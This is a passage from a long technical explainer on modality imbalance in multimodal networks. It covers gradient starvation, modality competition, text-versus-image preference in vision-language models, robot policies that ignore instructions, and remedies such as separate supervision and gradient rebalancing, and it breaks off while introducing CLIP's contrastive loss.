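| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.007% |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.03% |

All five models fit the training data perfectly. The starting value hardly matters with a single layer, as long as it is small, but it matters a great deal with two factors because smaller weights must compound for longer to eliminate the error, which widens the gap between the channels. A third factor makes growth faster than exponential and widens the gap further. If channel 1 later goes blank, the one-layer model still outputs 0.1y, but the two-factor model that started at 0.0001 outputs only 0.0015y, which a little noise would swamp.

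A network's design matters as well as its depth. The two-factor model keeps the channels separate at every layer, and a network that mixes them can behave differently. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) reports that gradient descent took linear networks of three designs along different paths, even though they started from the same coefficients.

### The first channel to be learned may be the less useful one

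In the example, channel 2 added nothing once the network had learned channel 1. More often, the second channel contains something unique, so some error remains and the network eventually learns that channel too. The network then neglects the second channel only for a phase of training. Zhang, Latham and Saxe developed a theory of this phase for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. They found that the phase lasts longer when the network merges its channels at a deeper layer.

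Their theory also implies that a network can learn a less useful channel first. For example, channel 1 could be changed to x₁ = 3(y + n), where n is random noise, independent of y, with mean 0 and variance 1, while x₂ = y stays the same. The best linear prediction from x₁ alone would then remove only half of the squared error, while x₂ alone would remove all of it. But early growth depends on the covariance between each channel and the answer, which is still 3 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2, so the network would again learn channel 1 first.

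If each weight is a product of two factors and starts very small, we can calculate how much later the better channel develops. Channel 1, the worse channel, reaches full size at time T. Channel 2 grows at a third of the speed, so at time T it has completed a third of its growth on a logarithmic scale. By then, channel 1 has removed half of the error that drives channel 2's growth, so channel 2 slows to half its former speed. Its remaining two thirds of growth take another 4T. A developer who stopped training between T and 5T would get a model that relied mainly on the worse channel.

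Zhang, Latham and Saxe call this superficial modality preference. Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in a small simulation in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*. Learning the first channel reduced the network's loss less than learning the second.

The preference can become permanent in an overparameterised network, one with more weights than it needs to fit the training examples. Such a network can use the noise in channel 1 to memorise the training answers, and then no error remains to train its use of channel 2. The theory assumes linear networks whose weights start near zero, though Zhang, Latham and Saxe found that it extends to nonlinear networks in some settings.

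### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. With two classes, the gradient from one example has size 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the other. The gradient is 0.5 when the scores are equal (m = 0) and 0.007 when m = 5. Once the network classifies an example confidently from one feature, that example contributes almost nothing to learning other features.

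*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for when a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to features of different strength. In one of its experiments, a small network learned to separate two classes of points on a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes along the horizontal axis, the network ignored the vertical coordinate almost entirely. This did not change with longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture or the usual methods for preventing overfitting.

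The paper defines starvation through the network's final response to each feature. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features, and let z₂* be the response to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers that response:

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

The one-layer worked example has this property, although its loss is different. If x₁ = s·y and x₂ = y, channel 2 ends up supplying 1/(1 + s²) of the prediction, or 50% when s = 1 and 10% when s = 3.

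*Gradient Starvation* proves the inequality for two-class problems with cross-entropy and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), when feature 1 is the stronger and the learning of the two features is coupled. The proof also assumes a network so wide that its output is effectively a linear function of its weights. These conditions exclude the compound growth of the two-factor example, so the theorem shows that the network learns the weaker feature less, but not that the network ignores it. A feature in the proof also differs from a channel, because it is a direction in the space of the network's weights, and one channel can contribute to many such directions.

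The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖². The penalty discourages extreme confidence, so examples that the network already gets right continue to produce a gradient. Under the assumptions of the proof, the penalty removes the coupling completely. The network trained with this penalty on the points in the plane used both coordinates and left a wider margin. The paper acknowledges that starvation can help when the dominant feature remains reliable after training, because ignoring weaker features prevents the network from overfitting to them.

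### Simplicity bias

A feature can also gain an advantage by being simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) constructed datasets in which several features each predicted the class perfectly but differed in complexity. One dataset joined handwritten digits to photographs, and either half of each image revealed the class. In the synthetic datasets, simpler features needed fewer thresholds to separate the classes.

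The experimenters then randomised one set of features across examples and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Randomising all the complex features left the AUC at 1.00, while randomising only the simplest one lowered it to about 0.5. The networks had learned nothing usable from the complex features, even though those features were perfectly predictive. The result held across several architectures, optimisers and regularisation methods.

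The idea of simplicity bias is hard to apply to ordinary data because it is seldom clear what counts as one feature or which feature is simpler. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that the earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets for this reason. They give a general definition of the bias and prove it for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a VLM.

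### Greedy learning and modality competition

Wu and colleagues applied similar reasoning to channels. Their greedy learner hypothesis holds that a network with several modalities comes to rely on whichever it learns from fastest, and then stops learning to use the others. They assume that every modality helps to predict the answer, that some predict it better than others, and that networks learn from them at different speeds. The hypothesis would explain why the gesture network described earlier depended on depth readings and hardly used colour.

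That network had a separate loss for each of its two branches, but this did not force it to learn from both modalities, because the connecting layers let the colour branch reduce its own loss by using depth. A separate loss guarantees learning from a channel only if the branch has no access to the other channel.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved a related result in *Modality Competition* for a late-fusion network, which processes each modality separately and adds the results at the end. In their model of the data, every class has a characteristic pattern in each modality, but there is a small probability, μ₁ for modality 1, that the pattern is too faint to identify. A network trained on modality 1 alone fits the training data perfectly and has an error rate of about μ₁ on new data, because it fails only when the pattern is faint.

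Joint training also fits the training data perfectly, but for each class only one modality's encoder learns the pattern. If p₁ and p₂ are the average chances that each modality comes out ahead, the joint network's error rate is approximately:

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

Because p₁ and p₂ sum to almost 1, this is a weighted average of the two single-modality error rates. Suppose the patterns are too faint in 2% of cases for modality 1 and 6% for modality 2, and the joint network learns only modality 1 for half of the classes and only modality 2 for the other half. Its error rate is then 4%, twice that of a network trained on modality 1 alone. A network that had learned both modalities for every class would fail only when both patterns were faint, which would be 0.12% of cases if the two were independent.

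Small random differences in the starting weights help to decide which modality the network learns. Early in training, the strength Γ with which an encoder responds to its pattern grows roughly as

Γ(t+1) ≈ Γ(t) + ηA·Γ(t)^(q−1)

where η is the step size, A is roughly constant and q is at least 3. This is faster than exponential growth, so it magnifies any early lead. With q = 3 and equal values of A, an encoder that starts at 0.011 reaches 1 when a rival that started at 0.010 has reached only about 0.1. A 10% lead has become a tenfold one. The modality with the stronger signal is more likely to get ahead, but Huang and colleagues prove that the weaker one always keeps some chance.

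The proof requires a large number of classes, small random starting weights, a fixed output layer and an activation function that follows a power law near zero. Huang and colleagues also show that the losing encoder, used on its own, has an error rate of at least 1/K for K classes. They call this almost random guessing, but the bound is weaker than that. A random guesser would have an error rate of 1 − 1/K, while a classifier that fails on a single class and is right about all the others would have an error rate of 1/K.

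Their experiment with product images and descriptions gives more direct evidence. The jointly trained network did worse than one trained on text alone. For some classes, including "fabric" and "business", the image encoder from joint training had zero accuracy, although a network trained only on images could recognise them.

Speed may not be the whole explanation. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the loss of a modality to the layers that merge the channels. Single neurons in those layers respond to features from several modalities, so noise from one gets mixed with useful signals from another. The paper proposes training the encoder of the lost modality to imitate the encoder of the one the model still uses, which helps separate the noise from the useful signals.

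### Language before vision

Developers build many VLMs by training a language model on text, training an image encoder separately and then connecting the two. Qwen3-VL is one recent example, while Gemini and Llama 4 learned from images and text together from an early stage.

Text pretraining gives the text channel a larger starting weight than the image channel. If both channels in the two-factor example deliver the same signal, y, and both weights start at 0.0001, each channel ends up supplying half of the prediction. But if pretraining has already raised the text weight to 0.5 while the image weight is still 0.0001, the result is different. The weights grow in proportion, so when the text weight has doubled to about 1, the image weight has only doubled to 0.0002. The image then supplies 0.02% of the prediction, although it is as informative as the text.

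*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a study from Meta and Oxford released in August 2026, tested how the timing of image training affects models with 2.3 billion parameters. Each model trained on one trillion tokens, which are word fragments or image patches. The researchers began with between 0 and 800 billion tokens of pure text, then used an equal mix of text and images for the rest. The longer they delayed the images, the worse the models became at nearly all visual tasks. Longer delays improved language ability at first, but the gains levelled off between 600 and 800 billion tokens.

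This comparison confounds timing with the amount of visual data. A model that started with 800 billion tokens of text had only 100 billion tokens of visual data left in its training budget, whereas a model trained on both from the beginning received 500 billion. The second model would probably have been better at visual tasks even if timing had no effect.

A second experiment removed the confound. Five models were pretrained on 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text, then all trained on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. In each model, the image-processing layers started from random weights. More text pretraining led to a pattern termed "vision laziness" in the study. The image-processing layers produced weaker activations both during and after training, the models gave less attention to image tokens, and the embeddings of the tokens that mark the start and end of an image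 became smaller.

The four measurements agree with each other and fit the theory. But they measure how strongly the visual pathway responds, and a pathway that responds more weakly could still transmit all the information the model needs. A swap test on the same five models would show whether their answers had become less dependent on the image. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so the study does not show how much the measurements vary by chance.

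Text training does not in itself harm vision. When the researchers fixed the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text from the start, every category of visual question answering improved. In one-trillion-token runs, raising the share of text from 10% to 50% increased average accuracy on visual questions from 32.7% to 37.0%, even though it reduced the share of captioned images from 45% to 25%. Language knowledge evidently helps a model interpret pictures if the model learns from text and images together.

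The study also trained language, image understanding and image generation in separate stages, testing all six possible orders. None of the orders, including those that put vision first, as in human development, matched joint training on visual tasks. Mixing in 12.5% of data from earlier stages reduced forgetting but closed only a small part of the gap.

Joint training from the start has drawbacks. Adding captioned images to a fixed amount of text slightly worsened language ability. In another test, with text and very simple images, a model that used the same weights for both had a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) 0.27 higher than a model trained on text alone. With separate feed-forward layers for text and images, perplexity was instead 0.21 lower than the text-only model's. The greatest practical drawback is that a developer who already has a good language model must train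 a new one from scratch to use this remedy.

### Medical images and clinical notes

In *UniMod*, a second study from August 2026, Gu, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B, an existing open VLM, to detect glaucoma from retinal photographs and doctors' notes. They first deleted diagnoses, drug names and related procedures from the notes. Even so, a model fine-tuned on the notes alone reached an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.734 for one fine-tuned on the photographs alone.

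Ordinary fine-tuning on both channels reached only 0.716, worse than either channel alone. By the end of training, the joint loss had fallen to 0.026, but the loss for predictions from the image alone was 0.774, worse than the 0.693 that would result from answering "50%" for every patient. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model had satisfied its training objective without learning to diagnose from the image.

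The gap between the two losses somewhat overstates the problem, because ordinary fine-tuning never trains the model to predict from the image alone. Results on a second dataset, which paired chest X-rays with radiology reports, suggest that the image representation contained more information than it seemed to. The image branch had an AUC of 0.33 on that dataset, well below chance. Reversing its ranking would give 0.67, so the representation did carry information about the diagnosis, but the readout used it in the wrong direction.

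Ablation is better evidence because it uses the model's normal output. Removing the photograph lowered the glaucoma model's AUC from 0.716 to 0.703, while removing the notes lowered it to 0.627, so the model depended more on the text. But reliance on text can't fully explain its poor performance, since the text-only model scored almost 0.1 higher. The joint loss was near zero but results on new patients were mediocre, which suggests that the model had also memorised its 7,000 training examples.

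### Supervising each channel separately

UniMod adds two losses to the joint one, training the model to diagnose from the image alone and from the text alone. An attention mask keeps the image and text representations separate, so the answer can't pass from one to the other as it could between the branches of Wu and colleagues' network. Two more terms pull together the representations of the same patient's image and notes, and those of different patients with the same diagnosis.

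On glaucoma, the AUC rose to 0.850. The joint loss ended at 0.415, far above the 0.026 of ordinary fine-tuning, which is consistent with less memorisation. The AUC fell to 0.813 without the image and to 0.736 without the text, so each channel was now about as useful as in a model trained on it alone. For the X-rays, the AUC was 0.966, only 0.005 above the text-only model's. A radiologist writes the report after seeing the X-ray, so the image may have added little information to the text.

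Separate supervision suits tasks like these, in which each channel gives a reasonable basis for an answer. It is a poor fit for synergistic tasks such as judging whether two coin tosses match, where a single-channel loss can fall below chance level only if the model memorises examples. Training a model to diagnose from notes alone could also encourage it to give confident answers when an image is missing. Gu and colleagues tested accuracy with missing channels, but not whether the model would report that one was missing.

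### Rebalancing the gradients

Other methods keep both channels in the same joint task and change how fast the network learns from each. OGM-GE, short for on-the-fly gradient modulation with generalisation enhancement, compares how confidently each modality predicts the answer during training and reduces the gradient of the one that is ahead. Wu and colleagues proposed a similar method based on a measure they call conditional learning speed. At each step, they divide the squared size of a component's gradient by the squared size of its weights, and they sum these values over training. For each modality's branch, they compare the total for the layers that bring in the other modality with the total for the branch's own layers. When the two modalities' learning speeds diverge, their algorithm directs training towards the slower one. It improved accuracy on new data for three datasets.

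Fernando and colleagues compared several methods with their own, MIMO. It gives each modality a separate loss and adds a penalty for whichever is furthest from the best loss it could achieve alone:

total loss = joint loss + λ · max over k of (loss of modality k − its best achievable loss)

Training therefore focuses on the modality the network has learned least well, and the focus shifts when another falls behind. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Equal weighting" adds a separate loss for each modality without prioritizing any. AGM and MMPareto are two other published methods for adjusting gradients.

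| Training method | CREMA-D (emotion) | UR-Funny (humour) | VGGSound (everyday events) | Kinetics-Sound (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 60.3 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| OGM-GE | 74.5 | not tested | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| AGM | 46.6 | 64.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Equal weighting | 65.5 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 60.7 |
| MMPareto | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| MIMO | 76.0 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 69.6 |

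Rebalancing can make a large difference. On CREMA-D, a set of video clips of people expressing emotions, a model trained on the video without sound scored 61.0%, slightly better than ordinary joint training. OGM-GE and MIMO both improved on joint training by about 15 points, but AGM lowered accuracy by almost 14. On UR-Funny, no method gained more than 1.5 points, and a model trained on text alone scored 63.7%. Fernando and colleagues suggest that this dataset may not produce a severe imbalance.

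Improving the weaker channel does not guarantee a better combined model. On CREMA-D, equal weighting raised the visual branch's accuracy from 23% to 60%, but combined accuracy reached only 65.5%. OGM-GE raised the visual branch only to 48%, yet its combined accuracy was 9 points higher than with equal weighting.

The extra computation varies widely. On CREMA-D, the training subroutine took an average of 0.038 seconds with ordinary joint training, 0.112 with OGM-GE, 0.309 with MMPareto and 0.037 with MIMO. On the other three datasets, MIMO took 1.7 to 2.7 times as long as ordinary training. These methods can also make the stronger channel less accurate. On CREMA-D, OGM-GE lowered the accuracy of the audio branch from 58% to 54%, and MIMO lowered it to 56%.

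Gu and colleagues argue that rebalancing is no substitute for separate supervision, because it slows the dominant channel without requiring the weaker one to learn anything. Their X-ray results support this: the rebalancing method OGM-GE reached an AUC of 0.918, well below the text-only model's 0.961. Their glaucoma results are less clear. OGM-GE scored 0.835, better than either channel alone. When they kept UniMod's alignment terms but replaced separate supervision with gradient modulation, the AUC was 0.849. They compare this with 0.857 for the full model, but their main results put it at 0.850, which would make the difference negligible.

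Equal reliance is also the wrong target when one channel is less dependable. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, argue from a bias-variance analysis that a model should rely on each modality in inverse proportion to its variance. By that rule, if one modality had four times the variance of the other, the model should rely 20% on the noisier one and 80% on the other.

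## Text over image and caption over pixels

Most vision-language models learn language before vision, which may bias them towards text. When a picture and a text conflict in tests, the models often follow the text when they shouldn't, but how strongly they favour it varies widely between models and tasks. In robot control, models often follow the image instead.

### True and false captions for the same picture

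In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept the picture and question fixed and changed only the accompanying text. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a description that supported the correct answer and a similar one that supported a wrong answer. A third version used an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The 5,500 questions covered everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. The researchers put a warning before the text that it might contain errors.

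LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model, correctly answered 79% of the questions about everyday photographs when no text was added. A true description raised its accuracy to 92%, an unrelated passage left it at 79%, and a false description cut it to 29%. The model was therefore responding to the content of the descriptions rather than to the presence of extra text.

To see which channel an answer followed, the researchers also asked each question with the picture alone and with the text alone. Where those two answers differed, they computed a text preference ratio:

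TPR = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

Here p_text is the share of questions on which the model, given both the text and the picture, repeated its text-only answer, and p_image is the share on which it repeated its picture-only answer. The table gives percentages for the everyday photographs.

| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, false description | TPR, false description |
|---|---|---|---|
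| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79 | 29 | 86 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83 | 43 | 68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86 | 51 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 71 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet | 67 | 68 | 10 |

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither channel, so it can understate the loss of accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29% but lost 35 points of accuracy. Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy on the photographs, but a false description lowered its accuracy on the mathematical figures from 56% to 49%. GPT-4o's accuracy on those figures fell from 59% to 41%.

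Models tended to follow the text when their text-only answer had high confidence and their image-only answer had low confidence, and to follow the image when this was reversed. Phi-3.5, a small open model, favoured the text more when it came before the image.

In the web page task, models had to identify a site's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code. This matters for security because a phishing site can put misleading brand names in its code. Misleading code cut the accuracy of Molmo-7B, another open model, from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 90%.

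The preference can also reverse within a single task. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* describes tests of six VLMs on mismatched pairs, such as an equation and a plotted curve with a different root. The models relied almost entirely on the equation when it was linear, but tended to follow the curve when the equation was a polynomial of degree three or four. When asked whether two points in a network were connected, they relied on the written description if the network had fewer than ten links, but followed the picture almost every time if it had 32 or more.

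The stronger models tended to follow the channel they had rated as easier to use, which is closer to a reasonable choice than to a fixed bias. This suggests that a single "text bias" score depends heavily on how hard the test's images and texts are to read.

### Misleading reports and medical scans

In medicine, the accompanying text is often an expert's report. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested six open VLMs, two of them adapted to medicine, on 10,000 chest X-rays with radiology reports and 2,000 eye scans with clinical notes. The models had to judge whether an X-ray was abnormal or whether a patient had glaucoma. The researchers then replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

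Swapping the image had little effect, but swapping the text turned many correct answers into wrong ones. For Qwen2-VL on the chest X-rays, the flip rate was above 75%. Some models did far worse than random guessing, and their confidence became less predictive of whether they were right. The difference between the effects of the two swaps was smaller for LLaVA-Med, one of the medical models.

The scoring treated the original diagnosis as correct whether the report or the image was swapped. A model that always followed the text would fail every case with a swapped report and pass every case with a swapped image. The flip rates show which channel the models favored, but not that favoring it was wrong. A radiologist's report records an expert's reading of the scan, and many of these models did badly with the image alone, so trusting the report may be the better policy for them on ordinary cases.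 The risk is that they would not notice a report filed under the wrong patient.

### Attention in five modalities

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, looked for text dominance beyond still images. They studied ten pairings of a model with a benchmark, covering image, video, audio, time series and graphs (networks of linked items). They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each input token contributes as the model generates its answer. Their Modality Dominance Index compares the average text token with the average token of the other modality:

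MDI = (A_T / |T|) / (A_O / |O|)

A_T and A_O are the total attention to text and to the other modality, and |T| and |O| are the numbers of tokens in each. An index above 1 means text receives more attention per token. The table gives values for the last two layers of each model. The final column shows the effect of repeating the non-text tokens ten times, which adds length but no information.

| Modality | Models | MDI | MDI with tokens repeated |
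|---|---|---|---|
| Image | five models | 15.6 to 33.1 | not tested |
| Video | two models | 87.0 and 157.5 | not tested |
| Audio | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Time series | ChatTS-14B | 3.5 | 16.3 |
| Graph | GraphGPT-7B | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Text dominated in four of the five modalities, with graphs as the exception. But the index depends strongly on how many tokens a format uses. In the model with an index of 157.5, the video tokens together still received 51% of the attention, because there were so many of them. Repetition alone turned the graph model from graph-dominant to text-dominant.

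A high index is also weak evidence of which channel determines the answer. Wu, Tang and colleagues removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping the most informative ones. The index fell from 15.6 to 3.5, but accuracy barely changed, from 33.2% to 33.7%. They also sorted questions by the index. In the fifth of questions with the highest index, removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10%, while in the lowest fifth it raised accuracy from 15% to 20%. They conclude that models give images too little attention where images matter most. In these results, answers depended most on the image where a high index suggested it was most neglected, so attention per token is a poor substitute for a swap test.

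### When a text-only model does best

*Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared models at recognising a speaker's intent, such as thanking, joking or taunting, from clips with a transcript, sound and video. Mistral-7B, which received only the transcript, did best on both datasets, scoring 82.9% on MIntRec (20 intents) and 65.2% on MIntRec2.0 (30 intents). The best multimodal model scored 72.8% and 58.6%, even though the task seems to need all three inputs. For example, a playful voice can turn "I hate you too!" from a criticism into a joke.

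This comparison favours Mistral-7B because the researchers fine-tuned it on the task. The multimodal networks they trained were much smaller, and they prompted GPT-4o and Claude without fine-tuning them. Comparing each model's scores on different inputs is fairer. On MIntRec, GPT-4o scored 60.4% from the transcript alone and 59.5% with six video frames added, while Claude went from 57.7% to 59.1%. SDIF, the best of the small networks, scored 69.9% from text alone and 72.8% from text, sound and video together, but only 28.5% from sound alone and 17.8% from video alone.

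Mullick and colleagues also report that over 90% of the examples require text. They assigned each example to the smallest set of channels from which a network classified it correctly or, if there was none, to the set that gave the correct label the highest probability. That total therefore includes examples that the network got wrong with every combination of channels. A firmer result is that text alone was the smallest sufficient set for about 70% of examples in MIntRec and 58% in MIntRec2.0. This mainly reflects the datasets, since a model loses little by ignoring the speaker's face when the words already reveal the intent.

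### Fourteen omni-modal models

A broader test helps to avoid overstating text dominance. In *Modality Fault Lines* (August 2026), Kang, Wu and colleagues tested 14 omni-modal models (which accept text, pictures or video, and sound), including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The 273 multiple-choice questions came from three public benchmarks, and human annotators checked that each was answerable from the three channels together.

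With clean inputs, the models scored between 64% and 84%. With only the text, they scored between 34% and 48%, on average 16 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The average clean score was about 49 points above chance, so text alone accounted for roughly a third of that gain. The share was 18% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 53% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the only model for which it exceeded half.

The annotators had discarded questions whose text gave away the answer, so the share may well be higher on unfiltered benchmarks. Other results from the same study suggest that the models did use the other channels. Removing the visual input lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84% to 71%. For all 14 models, damaging the picture or soundtrack hurt performance more on average than removing it, which could not happen if the models were ignoring those channels.

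Kang and colleagues also replaced one channel at a time with a mismatched one. They report that answers followed the text in 67% of conflicts, the visual input in 81% and the sound in 82%, so text had the least influence on this measure. The influence of text evidently differs between questions chosen to need several channels and captions written to mislead.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

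A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. Developers typically build one by training a VLM further on recorded demonstrations. Several studies found that the resulting robots don't follow instructions readily enough, whereas they should follow them too readily if VLMs favoured text as such.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a simulated robot that had learned to pick up salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a meaningless string such as "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements. When they removed the dressing, it grasped at the empty spot. Evidently, the familiar scene was enough to set off a memorised movement, and the robot was not using the image to check that the dressing was there.

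The training data can make instructions almost unnecessary. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy (the learned rule that converts inputs into movements) succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks without ever receiving an instruction in training or testing. A policy with instructions reached 47.8%. The scenes in training and testing were so similar that the policy could usually infer the task from the image alone.

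Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that the same policy design can depend on language for some tasks and not for others. When they gave policies an empty instruction in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 99% to 96% on tasks where the objects in the scene indicate the goal, but from 99% to 12% on tasks where one scene allows several goals. The success rate of another policy, π0.5, fell from 92% to 22% on the first set of tasks and from 90% to 6% on the second.

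A policy may appear to follow instructions when its actions depend largely on the image. In *LA4VLA* (2026), opposite instructions produced clearly different movements when each was paired with its usual image. Without the image, or with an unrelated image of the same scene, the movements were no longer clearly distinguishable.

#### Six policies on the same tasks

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated two shortcuts by testing six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks. They kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA reached for the original object's place, as if the instruction had not changed. Three models of the π family went to the place where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was now elsewhere. Those models used the object's name in the instruction but mostly ignored its position in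 the image.

The researchers then examined π0.5, which sometimes succeeded. Its attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm reached the object in only 29 of 200 trials under a strict criterion. Instructions could influence movement directly or through the image tokens, which helped to locate the named object. Blocking the route through the image tokens cut successful reaches from 29 to 0. Blocking the direct route raised them from 29 to 64, and with that route blocked, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes.

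This is unusually direct evidence, because the intervention changed the behaviour while the inputs stayed the same. The model already used the image to find the object, but a learned link from names to places usually overrode the result. The link was harmless in training, where both methods gave the same location. Zhang and colleagues used the finding to strengthen the image's influence and suppress the link while the model was running. On a larger benchmark with moved objects, task success rose from 17% to 41% without further training.

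Text therefore has no built-in advantage. A question about a photograph often predicts the answer, and a robot's surroundings often predict its task, so training favours text in the first case and vision in the second. But the data for the final task do not fully determine which shortcut a model takes. The six VLAs took different shortcuts on the same tasks, and π0.5 already differed from its two relatives before any of the three was fine-tuned on LIBERO.

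### Data that no channel can solve alone

If the data determine which channel a model relies on, one remedy is to build a dataset in which no single channel is enough. Hateful Memes, which Facebook released in 2020, is a well-known attempt. A caption and a picture can each be harmless while their combination is hateful. For example, "You smell wonderful today" is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a skunk. The dataset includes "benign confounders", which are versions of hateful memes made harmless by a new picture or caption.

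A small example shows how much this achieves. Suppose one hateful meme has a confounder of each kind:

| Caption | Picture | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | hateful |
| A | 2 | harmless |
| B | 1 | harmless |

A classifier that sees only the caption can reach an AUC of 0.75 by ranking caption A above caption B, because caption A is hateful half the time and caption B never is. Accuracy doesn't show this, since the classifier can get at most two of the three memes right, which it could also do by always answering "harmless". The same holds for a classifier that sees only the picture. If replacement captions tend to be worded differently from the originals, a model can learn that difference and apply it to new memes.

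Adding a fourth meme, with caption B and picture 2, would remove this clue only if that meme were hateful. Each caption and each picture would then be hateful half the time, so neither alone would predict the label. Such a set is hard to write, because the replacement caption and picture, each chosen to make a meme harmless, would have to be hateful together. Matched data therefore tend to weaken a shortcut without eliminating it, as the paired photographs in VQA v2 did. They can also shift the shortcut to the image and the answer options, as in the benchmarks that Madaan and colleagues examined.

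Wang and colleagues collected 620 clips in which a speaker's words suggest the wrong sentiment and the voice or face reveals the right one. Without special training, multimodal models got between 6% and 33% of these right. A program that simply reversed a text-only model's answer got 94% right without using the audio or video. A model trained only on such clips could therefore still rely on text alone, by learning to contradict the words while ignoring the speaker's voice and face.

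Wang and colleagues therefore added 280 clips in which the words are reliable and the face or a gesture misleads. Reversing the text-only answers solved under 1% of these. Clips with misleading words are more than twice as numerous, so the reversal trick would still score 65% overall, and the two scores have to be read separately. In related tests on a model that Wang and colleagues trained, removing the text raised accuracy on conflict cases from 17–59% to 63–87%, which shows that the model could use the other evidence but the text was overriding it.

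Deleting the examples that a model can solve from text alone is easier than writing new ones. Mullick and colleagues did this with their two intent datasets, removing over 70% of the examples from one and over 50% from the other. Every model then did much worse, and the performance of the small multimodal networks fell the most. Part of that drop is expected, because the deleted examples were also the easy ones, and the rest are harder even for a model that uses every channel well.

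### Prompting remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which channel to rely on, but the effect is small. Deng and colleagues added the instruction "Please focus on the image to answer the question". With false descriptions, this raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 29% to 34% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 51% to 55%. A prompt that appeals to visual evidence can even backfire when the image is missing, as it did in the *MIRAGE* experiments.

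Fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples with true, false and irrelevant descriptions worked far better. Accuracy with false descriptions rose to 71% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 83% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Accuracy with true descriptions fell by about five points because the models now relied less on text in general. The training also had to include some text-only examples, because without them models could start to reject text indiscriminately. The improvement carried over well to identifying brands on web pages, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained less than one point on mathematical figures.

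Another approach is to ask the model to look for a conflict before it answers. Megagon Labs compared three versions, none of which worked for every model and task. Asking directly whether the image and text disagreed worked well for stronger models, and GPT-4o detected 87% of conflicts in one mathematical task. Telling the model to analyse each channel step by step and then compare them helped GPT-4o mini most. The third version ran the model separately on the image and on the text, then had it compare the results. This takes three runs per question, and it worked best when the model was already good at using each channel alone.

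When a scan and a report disagree, either may belong to the wrong patient, and the model can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Even with a reliable conflict detector, a developer has to specify which channel the model should follow, or have it report the conflict and let a person decide.

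## The modality gap and what it explains

Researchers often connect a model's poor use of images or sound with a "modality gap", a term that has two meanings. The embedding gap is a separation between image vectors and text vectors, which some models place in different regions of one shared space. The performance gap is a drop in accuracy when a model is given the same question as a picture or a recording instead of typed text. A model can have either gap without relying on a single channel.

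### Contrastive training and the gap vector

The standard example of the embedding gap is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches images with captions. It has separate encoder networks for images and text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector of length 1, called an embedding, and the dot product of two embeddings measures their similarity. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

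CLIP learns from batches of N matching pairs. If xᵢ is the embedding of image i and yⱼ that of caption j, the loss for image i is:

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

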